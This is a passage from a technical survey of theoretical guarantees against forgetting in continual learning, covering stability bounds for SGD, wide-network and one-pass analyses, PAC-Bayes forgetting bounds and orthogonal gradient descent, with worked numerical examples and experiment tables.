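The proofs for random task orders compare a learner with a copy that skipped one task. Algorithmic stability similarly measures how much replacing one training example changes the trained model's loss. If no replacement changes the loss by much, the model must do about as well on unseen data as on its training data. This argument doesn't require a linear model or a joint solution, so it covers settings that the projection results do not.

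### Why stability bounds the generalisation gap

Let $S$ be a training set of $n$ examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ drawn independently from one distribution. Let $A(S)$ be the parameters after training on $S$, and let $f(w;z)$ be the loss of parameters $w$ at example $z$. Training is uniformly stable with constant $\epsilon$ if, for any two training sets that differ in one example and any $z$, the expected losses of the two trained models at $z$ differ by at most $\epsilon$.

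Now draw a fresh example $z_k'$, and let $S^{(k)}$ be $S$ with $z_k'$ in place of $z_k$. The two examples have the same distribution, so swapping their names leaves expected values unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}f(A(S);z_k)=\mathbb{E}f(A(S^{(k)});z_k').$$

The left-hand side is the expected loss on a training example. The expected loss on unseen data is $\mathbb{E}f(A(S);z_k')$, since $z_k'$ was not used in training. The right-hand side is the expected loss on the same example $z_k'$, but for a model whose training set differs from $S$ in one example. The two expected losses are therefore within $\epsilon$ of each other, and averaging over $k$ bounds the expected generalisation gap by $\epsilon$.

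The swap also works for an old task after the model has learned others, provided that the replaced example comes from the old task. But both models are now trained on all the later tasks before they are compared, so a proof has to track how the difference between them changes during that training. It must also bound the rise in training loss on the old task separately, because stability doesn't bound it.

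Since $\epsilon$ has to cover every pair of training sets, it does not depend on the data distribution, as *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out. The true gap may be much smaller.

### Convex losses

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) used this definition, which goes back to Bousquet and Elisseeff, to bound the generalisation gap of SGD. Zheng and colleagues extended the approach to a sequence of $T$ tasks with $N$ SGD steps each. They assume that moving the parameters by a distance $\delta$ changes the loss on any example by at most $L\delta$ and its gradient by at most $\beta\delta$. Logistic regression with bounded inputs meets both conditions and is convex. Squared loss meets the first only if the parameters stay in a bounded region.

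Run SGD on two training sets that differ in one example of task $i$, and let both runs pick the same positions in the data at every step. With probability $1-1/n$ a step uses the same example in both runs. If the loss is convex and the learning rate $\eta$ is at most $2/\beta$, such a step cannot increase the distance between the two parameter vectors. With probability $1/n$ the step uses the changed example, and the distance grows by at most $2\eta L$. Adding up the expected growth over the task and multiplying by $L$ to convert distance into loss gives

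$$\epsilon\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\eta_t.$$

In later tasks the two runs train on identical data, so the distance between them cannot grow. The bound on task $i$'s generalisation gap therefore stays the same however many tasks follow.

With a constant learning rate $c$, the bound is $2cL^2N/n$. For SGD on single examples, $N/n$ is the number of passes over the data, so a learner that always makes ten passes gets no better guarantee from a larger dataset. If the learning rate falls as $c/t$ within each task, the bound is of order $\ln N/n$ and shrinks as the dataset grows.

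Zheng and colleagues bound forgetting on unseen data by adding the bounds on the gap before and after the later tasks. This discards any cancellation between the two gaps. On the toy route C, B, A, for example, the gaps cancel exactly, but their sizes add up to 1.

### Gradient alignment

For the training loss $R_i$ of an old task, one SGD step on a later task, with gradient $g$, gives

$$R_i(w-\eta g)-R_i(w)\le-\eta\,\langle\nabla R_i(w),g\rangle+\tfrac12\beta\eta^2L^2.$$

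This holds for non-convex losses too. Summing the inner products over all later steps, weighted by the learning rate, gives the *cumulative gradient alignment* $\mathcal{G}_i$. It is positive if the later tasks' gradients mostly point the same way as the old task's. With $\bar{\mathcal G}$ for its average over the old tasks, the full bound for a convex loss and a constant rate is

$$-\bar{\mathcal G}+\frac{\beta c^2L^2NT}{4}+\frac{4cL^2N}{n}.$$

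Only the last term contains $n$, so more data alone does not reduce the bound to zero. The middle term grows with the number of tasks and steps. Restarting the learning rate decay $c/t$ in each task replaces $N$ with at most 2 in the middle term and with $1+\ln N$ in the last. If the learning rate instead keeps falling across task boundaries, both terms become very small.

Zheng and colleagues compare trends but do not compute the bound's value. Their main experiment on CIFAR-100 has ten tasks with up to 4,500 examples each, $c=0.1$ and, in one set of runs, 3,550 updates per task. The table applies the convex formulas to these numbers with $L=\beta=1$. A real network's constants are unknown and probably larger. If losses lie between 0 and 1, any bound above 1 is trivial.

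| Learning rate | Bound without alignment term | Most that alignment term can add | Most that training can lower the loss on task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 89 | 1,775 | no restriction |
| Decay restarted in each task | 0.051 | 4.4 | 0.88 |
| Continuous decay | 0.0001 | 0.088 | 0.011 |

With restarted decay, the guarantee depends on the alignment, and measuring that requires old tasks' gradients throughout later training. Continuous decay guarantees forgetting below 0.09 without any measurement, but only because the parameters hardly move after the first task. The same assumptions imply that the model can barely learn task 10. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) similarly notes that, for a single task, a small generalisation gap is not enough for low test error, because SGD may not reach a low training error in the available steps.

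The experiments showed this trade-off. Zheng and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier, with three random seeds per setting. Networks trained with either decaying schedule generally forgot less than those trained with the constant one. Continuous decay kept forgetting near zero but gave the lowest accuracy. The trends were similar for a residual network trained on a second benchmark, which had 20 tasks. When the number of examples per task rose from 500 to 4,500 with the number of updates fixed, the generalisation gaps shrank as predicted.

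They also estimated the alignment. Under continuous decay, the negative of the alignment closely followed the measured rise in training loss. Under constant rates, the alignment was large and positive, especially for early tasks, even though forgetting was generally worst there. Positive alignment is therefore a poor sign of low forgetting when steps are large, because the middle term can outweigh it. GEM, a method that uses stored examples to remove conflicts between gradients, had the highest accuracy under the constant and restarted schedules but did not help under continuous decay.

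### Non-convex losses

Without convexity, a gradient step on shared data can increase the distance between two runs by a factor of $1+\eta\beta$. Later tasks then amplify the effect of an example from task $i$ by at most $(eN)^{c\beta(T-i)}$ if the step-size decay restarts with each task, and by at most $(T/i)^{c\beta}$ if it continues across tasks. For $c\beta=1$, 3,550 steps per task and nine later tasks, these bounds are about $10^{36}$ and 10.

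The proof has two cases, depending on whether SGD has picked the changed example by step $t_0$. The two runs are identical until SGD first picks it, and the probability that this happens by step $t_0$ is at most $t_0/n$. If it does, the losses differ by at most 1, because this theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1. (Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no upper limit.) Otherwise, the runs start to diverge only after step $t_0$, when the learning rate is lower. The bound comes from choosing the $t_0$ that makes it smallest.

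With restarted decay, the bound is at most $N/n$, so it vanishes as data increase if $N$ grows more slowly than $n$. In the example above, the best choice is to wait until the end of the task, which gives the full $N/n$, or 0.79. This is below 1, but it only bounds the chance that SGD ever used a given training example. The experiments trained on mini-batches in repeated passes, so they used every training example in the first pass, and this part of the argument gives no guarantee for them.

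With continuous decay and $L=1$, the bound on the old tasks' gaps is at most about 0.04 in the same example, because later tasks hardly move the parameters.

### A wide network on orthogonal tasks

Amplification is much weaker in a very wide network because the network's output is almost linear in its weights near their starting point. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar use this in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* to prove that training and test forgetting vanish in one specific setting.

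Each task has two classes in $p$ dimensions. One class forms clusters around $\mu_+$ and $-\mu_+$, the other around $\mu_-$ and $-\mu_-$, with a little Gaussian noise. This is the layout of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, which no linear classifier can solve. The cluster directions are orthogonal within and between tasks. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units that square their inputs, and gradient descent trains only the weights into that layer, for $N$ steps per task at a constant learning rate $\eta$.

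The loss is the hinge loss, $\max\{0,1-y f(x)\}$, and the proof keeps the network's outputs below 1 throughout. The loss is then a straight line in the output, so its slope does not depend on what the network has already learned. In the limit of infinite width, each task simply adds its own term to the output:

$$f(x)\approx\eta N\,x^\top(A_1+\dots+A_T)\,x,\qquad A_j=\frac1n\sum_{(u,y)\in\text{task }j}y\,uu^\top,$$

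apart from the random output of the untrained network. The sum is the same in any order, and the same as if the learner had trained on all the tasks together. Task $j$ affects an example $x$ from an earlier task only through $x^\top A_jx$. This is close to zero because the clusters are orthogonal, but a finite sample leaves some noise in $A_j$. More data for *later* tasks reduces that noise, and so reduces forgetting of the earlier ones.

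Up to logarithmic factors, the rise in training loss on task $i$ is at most of order

$$\frac{\eta N\sqrt{T-i}}{p\sqrt n}+\frac{\eta N\sqrt{T-i}}{p^2\,\mathrm{polylog}(p)}+\frac{\eta^2N^2T^2}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\mathrm{polylog}(p)$ is a power of $\log p$. The sufficient conditions are about $p^2$ for $\eta N$, $p^2T$ for the number of examples per task and $p^8T^4$ for the width, with a number of tasks that grows at most as a power of $\log p$. The middle term contains neither $n$ nor $m$. For data of a fixed dimension, extra examples and extra width therefore cannot push the bound to zero, and even as $p$ grows it falls only logarithmically.

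For unseen data, Taheri and colleagues define the *delayed generalisation gap*, which is the gap on task $i$ after the model has learned all $T$ tasks. They compare the learner with one that left out a single example of task $i$. Training on task $i$ separates the two by about $\eta N/n$, and each later step increases the distance by a factor of at most about $1+\eta/\sqrt m$. The delayed gap is therefore at most of order

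$$\frac{\eta N}{n}\,e^{\eta N(T-i+1)/\sqrt m}.$$

This part holds for almost any data distribution. It shrinks as $1/n$ if the number of steps is fixed, but grows exponentially with both steps and tasks unless the network is wide enough. Adding it to the training bound gives the bound on test forgetting, since the hinge loss on the training data is close to zero right after each task.

One of their experiments used $p=50$, three tasks, 1,000 hidden units, 2,500 examples per task and 200 steps at $\eta=2$. The conditions on data and steps are within about a factor of six of these values, but the width condition requires on the order of $p^8T^4$ hidden units, or about $3\times10^{15}$. At the width they used, the last training term is about 46,000 and the bound on the delayed gap is about $5\times10^{15}$, ignoring constants. A width of 1.4 million would reduce the delayed gap bound to 0.43,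 so the extreme width requirement comes from the bound on training loss.

A sharper version covers losses such as the logistic loss, whose slope shrinks as the loss does. It replaces the number of steps with the training loss summed over those steps, which is much smaller if the network learns quickly. For the first XOR task, the gap then depends only logarithmically on $N$. The proof assumes, but does not show, that leaving out one example changes later training losses by at most a constant factor. The result also can't be combined with the training bound, because that bound uses the hinge loss.

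Taheri and colleagues also ask whether adding the penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2$ would help. In the infinite-width limit, it has the same effect as a smaller step size, so it is just another way to stop early. With $\eta\lambda=0.01$, for example, 200 penalised steps move the parameters as far as 87 ordinary ones.

The networks in the experiments performed much better than the bounds guarantee. On the XOR data, raising the sample size from 2,500 to 5,000 per task reduced forgetting, as did widening the network from 100 to 1,000 units, but widening it from 1,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference. On MNIST, with 50 examples for the first task, more data for the second generally reduced average forgetting of the first over 15 runs. A small transformer showed the same pattern. In a larger one, extra data for the second task reduced forgetting up to about 250 examples and then increased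 it, which the theory does not explain.

### One pass over each task

These experiments usually fixed the number of steps and varied the amount of data. In online continual learning, the learner sees each example once, so more data also means more steps. Cao and colleagues study this case with SGD that makes one shuffled pass over $n$ examples per task. They bound the optimisation error directly, without using stability. Their reference point for each task is the minimiser $w_i^\star$ of that task's training loss, so the results do not cover unseen data.

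They first assume that every example's loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu>0$ in every direction. The gradients change at a rate of at most $\beta$, and $\eta\le1/\beta$. One pass then multiplies the expected squared distance to the current task's optimum by at most $(1-\eta\mu)^n$, plus some noise. To convert this into a distance from an old optimum, the proof uses the inequality $\|a+b\|^2\le2\|a\|^2+2\|b\|^2$ twice, which makes the factor $q=4(1-\eta\mu)^n$. If $q<1$, expected forgetting, measured by squared distance, is at most

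$$\frac1{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big[(q+2)\sum_{j>i}q^{T-j}\|w_i^\star-w_j^\star\|^2+V\sum_{s=0}^{T-i-1}q^s\Big].$$

Here $V$ is the noise term. This bound stays finite however many tasks arrive, provided their optima stay within a bounded region. If $q>1$, the corresponding bound grows exponentially with $T$.

As $n$ increases, the part of the bound that depends on the distances between optima falls towards twice the average squared distance from the old optima to the last one. This limit is within a factor of two of the true value for a learner that reaches each optimum exactly. But $V$ is at least $\eta^2n\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared gradient at the optimum, so the whole bound eventually grows with the amount of data.

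This growth seems to come from the proof rather than from SGD. Suppose the model has one parameter and each example has loss $\frac12(w-z)^2$, where the values $z$ have variance 1. For $\eta=0.01$, the noise in the final parameter has a variance of about 0.005 after any long pass, but $V$ is at least 0.25 for 5,000 examples.

For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the bound contains a free parameter $\rho>1$. With the best choice of $\rho$, the bound grows roughly as $T^2$. For six tasks whose optima are all at squared distance 1 from one another, it is at least 119, whereas a learner that reached every optimum exactly would have a forgetting of 1.

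Cao and colleagues tested the three factors in their theory (data amount, task similarity and task order) on sequences of six tasks, using small fully connected networks. The table gives final accuracy and backward transfer (negative when the model forgets), both in percentage points and averaged over five seeds. The three experiments have different set-ups, so values are comparable only within an experiment.

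| Experiment | Setting | Permuted MNIST: accuracy | Permuted MNIST: transfer | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per task | 1,500 | 72.5 | 3.0 | 44.4 | −18.0 |
| | 2,500 | 68.7 | −7.3 | 42.5 | −24.8 |
| | 5,000 | 57.9 | −15.6 | 39.5 | −25.3 |
| Difference between target task and task 1 | 0% | 75.1 | 0.6 | 17.7 | −22.4 |
| | 40% | 71.0 | −4.5 | 16.9 | −23.7 |
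| | 100% | 70.2 | −5.5 | 14.3 | −26.5 |
| Positions between two similar tasks | 1 | 75.4 | 5.9 | 23.6 | 2.0 |
| | 3 | 74.2 | 5.8 | 23.2 | 1.8 |
| | 5 | 73.6 | 5.3 | 21.7 | −0.5 |

More data per task increased forgetting. Cao and colleagues link this to the noise terms in their bounds, but they also mention that more data in a single pass means more updates, which I find a simpler and more convincing explanation. With batches of 128, the learner made about 12 updates per task in the smallest setting and about 39 in the largest. Even without noise, forgetting is zero if the learner makes no updates and greatest if it reaches the last optimum. This explanation also reconciles the result with the earlier experiments, where extra data reduced forgetting at a fixed number of steps.

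Less similar tasks caused more forgetting. This fits the bounds, which never decrease as the distance between optima grows. For the same reason, the bounds cannot reproduce cases in which forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity.

The evidence on task order is weaker. Placing the two similar tasks next to each other gave the best results, although on permuted MNIST the difference in transfer was only 0.6 points. The bounds favour this order if $q>1$ or the loss is merely convex, and favour spreading similar tasks apart if $q<1$. Since the networks' losses are not convex, $q$ is undefined, and either outcome would have agreed with one of the cases. Cao and colleagues note that the order preferred when $q>1$ reflects their particular bound and not a property of SGD.

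## PAC-Bayes guarantees

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds can be tighter when the data are easy, because they contain the training loss that the learner reached and a measure of how far it moved to get there. Stability bounds don't have this advantage because they have to cover every pair of training sets. David McAllester published an early PAC-Bayes bound in 1999.

### A bound from scratch

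The learner outputs a probability distribution over models and draws a model from it for each prediction. Let $P$ be a distribution chosen before seeing the data, called the prior, and $Q$ one chosen afterwards, called the posterior. Despite the names, $Q$ need not come from Bayes' rule. Write $\mathcal{L}(Q)$ for the average training loss of models drawn from $Q$ and $G(Q)$ for their expected loss on new data, with all losses between 0 and 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

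$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

is zero when the two distributions are equal, and large when $Q$ concentrates on models that were improbable under $P$.

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, starts from a simple version. Fix a number $\kappa>0$ in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, every $Q$ satisfies

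$$G(Q)\le\mathcal{L}(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\kappa}+\frac{\kappa}{8n}.$$

The proof rests on a change of measure. For any function $g$ of the parameters,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\,g(w)\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{g(w)},$$

which follows from Jensen's inequality after rewriting the average over $P$ as a weighted average over $Q$. Now set $g=\kappa(G-\mathcal{L})$. For a single model chosen without looking at the data, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expected value of $e^{g}$ by $e^{\kappa^2/8n}$. Since $P$ does not depend on the data, the same limit holds after averaging over $P$. By Markov's inequality, the average exceeds $e^{\kappa^2/8n}/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, and dividing by $\kappa$ gives the bound. The random event involves only $P$, so the learner can pick $Q$ however it likes.

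Suppose an engineer has 1,024 candidate pedestrian detectors, a uniform prior over them, 1,000 training images, $\delta=0.05$ and $\kappa=200$. Putting all the probability on the best detector, which has a training error of 4%, gives a divergence of $\ln1024\approx6.93$ and a test error of at most 11.5%. Spreading the probability evenly over 16 good detectors, with an average training error of 5%, reduces the divergence to $\ln64\approx4.16$ and the bound to 11.1%. The bound falls despite the higher training error because the choice depends less on the data.

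For neural networks, the usual distributions are Gaussians centred on a weight vector. If $P$ and $Q$ both have standard deviation $s$ in every weight, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2s^2$. Moving a million weights by 0.01 each, with $s=0.1$, gives a divergence of 5,000. Even with the best $\kappa$, this adds 1.58 to the training error for 1,000 examples, which makes the bound useless. For 60,000 examples, it adds 0.20. A larger $s$ lowers the divergence, but the extra noise in the weights usually raises the training loss.

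### From future tasks to past ones

Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian bound for Lifelong Learning*, applied PAC-Bayes analysis to sequences of tasks. Rather than bounding forgetting, they bound the expected loss on a future task in terms of the average loss on the tasks observed so far. This requires future and observed tasks to be related, so they treat all tasks as draws from a common source. The learner carries forward knowledge about which priors work well. The gap between the two losses has one part due to the limited number of examples per task and another due to the limited number of tasks, so unlimited data from three tasks would still not guarantee good performance on a fourth. *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (2024) extends this work to agents that learn by trial and error.

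Forgetting does not arise in that setting, since each task can have its own predictor. A bound on forgetting concerns one evolving model and particular tasks it learned earlier. The tasks need not come from a common source, but the bound requires some information about how the old tasks relate to the new ones.

### Bounding the loss on an old task

Friedman and Meir (2026), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, bound forgetting for exemplar-free methods, which do not store examples from old tasks. Their upper bounds apply to any model and learning algorithm. Let $Q_i$ be the learner's distribution after task $i$ and $Q_T$ the one after the final task. They measure forgetting on unseen data, so for task $i$ it is

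$$G_i(Q_T)-G_i(Q_i).$$

This is the whole change in test loss, including the generalisation gaps that bounds on training loss leave out.

The change of measure leads to a bound of this kind when $Q_i$ takes the place of the prior. Setting $g=\kappa(G_i-\mathcal{L}_T)$ gives

$$G_i(Q_T)\le\mathcal{L}_T(Q_T)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_T\,\|\,Q_i)}{\kappa}+\frac1\kappa\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q_i}e^{\kappa(G_i(w)-\mathcal{L}_T(w))}.$$

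Subtracting $G_i(Q_i)$ from both sides turns it into a bound on forgetting. The quantities on the right have quite different roles:

- $\mathcal{L}_T(Q_T)$ is the training loss on the *current* task, which the learner can always compute.
- The divergence measures how far the learner has moved since task $i$. Computing it requires a stored copy of $Q_i$, but no data.
- The logarithm measures the mismatch between the tasks. It is large if some models that were probable after task $i$ do much worse on task $i$ than on the current task.

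The derivation requires no assumptions about the loss surface, the number of parameters or the optimiser, but the learner must output a distribution. The divergence between two different fixed weight vectors is infinite, so an ordinary network needs noise added around its weights, and the guarantee then applies to the noisy network.

### What a learner can certify without old data

The mismatch term contains $G_i$, the old task's test loss. If nothing is known about it except that losses lie between 0 and 1, the change of measure can be applied to $G_i$ alone. Choosing the best $\kappa$ then gives

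$$G_i(Q_T)-G_i(Q_i)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q_T\,\|\,Q_i)}.$$

This bound needs no data, but it is very restrictive. To guarantee forgetting below 0.1, the divergence must stay below 0.02. For the Gaussian network with $s=0.1$, the whole weight vector can then move by at most 0.02, compared with a distance of 10 in the earlier example.

A more basic obstacle is that the same inequality also limits how much the move from $Q_i$ to $Q_T$ can reduce the training loss on the new task. Its bound on forgetting can therefore never be smaller than that reduction. If a learner lowers its training loss on the new task by 0.3, the inequality cannot certify forgetting below 0.3, even if the update caused no forgetting.

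An example with two detectors, A and B, shows what old data add. After task 1, the learner uses each with probability ½. On task 2, A has a loss of 0.1 and B a loss of 0.5, so the learner raises its probability of using A to 0.9. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.37.

| Task 1 losses of A and B | Actual forgetting | Bound without old data | Bound with old losses |
|---|---|---|---|
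| 0.1 and 0.3 | −0.08 | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

The bound without old data gives the same value in both cases, because the learner made the same move in both. It is also close to the best possible, since forgetting would be 0.4 if A were always wrong on task 1 and B always right. The full bound is exact here for a suitable $\kappa$ (about 11 in the first row and 3.7 in the second), although it is usually somewhat loose with more than two models.

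The bound can be tight, but only with information about the old task. Its mismatch term contains the old task's test loss, which has to be estimated from that task's examples. The learner is "exemplar-free" only in training, and someone still has to keep old examples to compute the guarantee.

In principle, the learner could avoid this by drawing a thousand weight vectors from $Q_i$ right after task $i$, while its held-out data are still available, then measuring each one's loss and storing the losses with the random seeds. Later it could regenerate the vectors and run them on the new task's data. For each old task, it would need to keep the losses, the seeds and a copy of $Q_i$ instead of the old images.

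The exponential makes the average hard to estimate from samples. With a divergence of 5,000, $\kappa$ must exceed 5,000 before the divergence term drops below 1. But even at $\kappa=1000$, a region of weights with probability one in a million whose mismatch is 0.05 higher than elsewhere contributes about $5\times10^{15}$ times as much to the average as all other weights combined. A thousand samples would almost certainly miss that region, so the estimate is reliable only when the learner has moved very little or when a further assumption limits how much the mismatch can vary.

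### Gibbs posteriors and oracle bounds

If the learner treats $Q_i$ as its prior for the new task, the distribution that minimises the current training loss plus the divergence term is the *Gibbs posterior*,

$$Q_T(w)\propto Q_i(w)\,e^{-\kappa\mathcal{L}_T(w)}.$$

The Gibbs posterior multiplies each model's old probability by a factor that shrinks as that model's new training loss grows. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that it naturally suits PAC-Bayes theory because both make the same trade-off between training loss and divergence from the old distribution.

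Friedman and Meir use Gibbs posteriors for their oracle bounds. An oracle bound compares the learner with the best choice available to someone who knows the true losses, so it explains when forgetting should be small but doesn't supply a number that a learner can compute. Because the Gibbs posterior is the minimiser, any other distribution can stand in for $Q_T$ on the right-hand side of the bound above, and the inequality still holds. Putting in $Q_i$ itself removes the divergence:

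$$G_i(Q_T)\le\mathcal{L}_T(Q_i)+\frac1\kappa\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q_i}e^{\kappa(G_i(w)-\mathcal{L}_T(w))}.$$

The old models' loss on the new task and the mismatch between the tasks determine the bound. If the old models already do well on the new task, and their losses on the two tasks are similar, the loss on the old task must stay low.

For a single update of this kind there is even an exact formula, which follows from the definition of the Gibbs posterior:

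$$G_i(Q_T)-G_i(Q_i)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{w\sim Q_i}\big(G_i(w),\,e^{-\kappa\mathcal{L}_T(w)}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q_i}e^{-\kappa\mathcal{L}_T(w)}}.$$

Among the models still probable after task $i$, forgetting is negative if those that do well on the new task also tend to do well on the old one, and positive if they tend to do badly on it. Even tasks that look very different cause no forgetting if all of these models have the same loss on the old task.

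### The algorithm and the experiments

Friedman and Meir also derive a training algorithm from their bounds. Once $Q_i$ and the new data are fixed, the learner can lower the right-hand side only through its current training loss and the divergence. For two tasks, this means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_T(Q)+\frac{1}{\kappa}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_{T-1}).$$

With Gaussians of equal, fixed variance, the divergence penalises all parameters equally for moving away from their previous values. If each weight has its own variance, the penalty is larger for weights that earlier tasks determined precisely, much as in elastic weight consolidation. The PAC-Bayes derivation also gives a reason to average the loss over noisy weights, and it links the penalty to test loss.

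With more than two tasks, a learner can stay close to the previous distribution at every step and still drift far from earlier ones. If the centre of a Gaussian moves the same distance in the same direction on each of ten tasks, its divergence from the starting distribution is 100 times that of a single step. The guarantee for the oldest task can therefore become useless.

*Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning* changed its empirical claims between versions. The 2024 version reported that the algorithm improved both forward transfer (the benefit to later tasks) and backward transfer. The 2026 abstract instead emphasises "tight and practical bounds on forgetting" for several problems and algorithms.

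Better backward transfer does little to show that a bound on forgetting is tight, because even a constant bound of zero holds when later training improves performance on old tasks. A demanding test would include tasks that badly damage old performance and check whether the bound rises with the damage while staying below its trivial maximum.

The claim that the bound is "practical" is harder to accept. Anyone with 1,000 unused test examples from an old task can compare the old and new models on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, true forgetting then exceeds the measured value by more than 0.08 with probability at most 5%, regardless of the network's size or how far its weights moved. If the bound needs the same kind of examples, it has to offer something this test does not. It does help to explain forgetting and to design a training objective, but it would be more useful for certifying a finished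 model if the old-task quantities could be computed once and the data then deleted.

### Guarantees for learning new tasks

The need for old data comes from looking backwards. In a follow-up presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Friedman and Meir, in *PAC-Bayes bounds for cumulative loss in Continual Learning*, bound the test loss on each task right after the model learns it. This measures plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. With $Q_0=P$ and $n$ examples per task, the bound has the form

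$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^TG_i(Q_i)\le\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T\Big[\mathcal{L}_i(Q_i)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\,\|\,Q_{i-1})}{\kappa}\Big]+C(\kappa,n,T).$$

For losses between 0 and 1, one valid choice of $C$ is $\kappa/(8n)+\ln(1/\delta)/(\kappa T)$. The learner fixes $Q_{i-1}$ before task $i$'s data arrive, so it is a valid prior. Every term can be computed during training without returning to an old task. *PAC-Bayes bounds for cumulative loss in Continual Learning* reports non-vacuous bounds on several image problems and tight oracle bounds on linear regression.

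As both $n$ and $T$ go to infinity, the oracle bound compares the learner on each new task with two reference models: the best compromise for all the earlier tasks and the best model for the most recent of them. The learner's average loss is at most the average of the lower of the two models' losses on each task. When tasks change slowly, the best model for the previous task is a good starting point, and the bound scales with the rate of change. The bound does not limit forgetting, because a detector that learned each country perfectly and forgot it in the next would still have a low cumulative loss.

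### The tasks at hand and all possible tasks

An engineer can use the supremum bounds for linear regression before collecting any data, because they hold for any jointly realizable tasks, even those an adversary picks. Evron and colleagues derived these bounds from the structure of linear models, so the guarantee covers only models with that structure.

A PAC-Bayes bound can be used with any model and with conflicting tasks, but its value is known only after training and applies to the specific tasks trained on. When its terms are estimated from samples, it can fail with probability up to $\delta$ because the samples were unrepresentative. Dividing $\delta$ equally among 100 old tasks makes the bounds hold for all of them at once and adds only $\ln100\approx4.6$ to the $\ln(1/\delta)$ term in each bound. *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning* (2025) computes bounds that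 hold simultaneously for ten CIFAR-100 tasks, though with a learner that stores examples.

The inequality that uses no old data combines the two approaches. It takes the learner's update as given and bounds forgetting on every old task with losses between 0 and 1, including a task that the update harms most. For the two detectors, it gave an upper bound of 0.43, while actual forgetting was −0.08. A bound computed from the old task's losses equalled the actual forgetting but applied only to that task.

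## Guarantees that need stored data or gradients

A learner can avoid the near-total forgetting that plain gradient descent shows in its worst task order by storing gradients, old examples, or a description of all remaining solutions. Most guarantees need much more storage than people use in practice, and lower bounds on memory show that part of this storage is unavoidable.

### Orthogonal gradient descent

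Mehrdad Farajtabar and colleagues proposed orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) in 2019. After each task, the learner stores the gradient of the network's output, $\nabla_w f(x;w)$, for some of the training examples. A small change to the weights at right angles to this gradient leaves the prediction on $x$ almost unchanged. During later tasks, the learner removes the stored directions from every update:

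$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\Pi\,g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the current loss and $\Pi$ projects onto the directions perpendicular to all stored gradients.

In the toy detector, the gradient for an example is its input. After country A, the learner stores (1, 0, 0), so training on country B can no longer change the first parameter. The learner fits B by raising the second parameter to 1, which also fits C. Forgetting on the route A, B, C is therefore zero, compared with 0.126 for plain training.

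*Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that, in the neural tangent kernel regime, orthogonal gradient descent never changes the prediction on an example once it has stored that example's gradient. In this regime the output is linear in the weights, so the stored gradient stays correct, and every later update is perpendicular to it. A learner that stores the gradients of all training examples therefore has zero forgetting on the training data, for any tasks in any order.

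This theorem doesn't guarantee that the model can learn the new tasks. If two tasks attach different labels to the same image, the learner keeps the first label forever. Even without conflicts, the learner can't move in any direction once it has stored $d$ linearly independent gradients.

For unseen data, the main term of their bound has a simple form when there is no ridge penalty and each task has $n$ examples:

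$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{T} g_j\,\delta_j.$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the distance the weights move during task $j$, and $g_j$ is the root-mean-square length of that task's gradients after the learner removes the stored directions. The sum covers all tasks, so the guarantee for the first task weakens as more tasks arrive. If every $g_j$ and $\delta_j$ is 1 and $n=1000$, the term exceeds 1 after 31 tasks, which makes the bound useless for losses between 0 and 1.

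Ordinary networks violate the theorem's assumptions because their gradients change during training and memory is limited. To measure the effect of this gradient change, Bennani and colleagues compared OGD with OGD+, a variant that also stores old examples and recomputes their gradients after each task. The last two columns give the average loss of accuracy on old tasks, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Parameters per training example | OGD | OGD+ |
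|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB-200 | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Recomputing the gradients helped on the two MNIST benchmarks, where the networks were smallest relative to the data. It made no clear difference on the other two, which suggests that changing gradients were not the main problem there. Forgetting was still substantial, even with more than a thousand parameters per example. In a separate test on the stored examples, which the theorem covers, wider networks forgot less. On CIFAR-100 and CUB-200, OGD also had lower final accuracy than synaptic intelligence, which stores only an importance weight for each parameter.

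Storage is the other difficulty, because each gradient has as many entries as the network has weights. With a million weights, 200 gradients per task and 20 tasks, the learner stores four billion numbers, or 16 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The 4,000 CIFAR images used to compute those gradients take up about 12 megabytes. Bennani and colleagues used small networks on the harder benchmarks because OGD did not scale to large ones.

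### The overlap matrix

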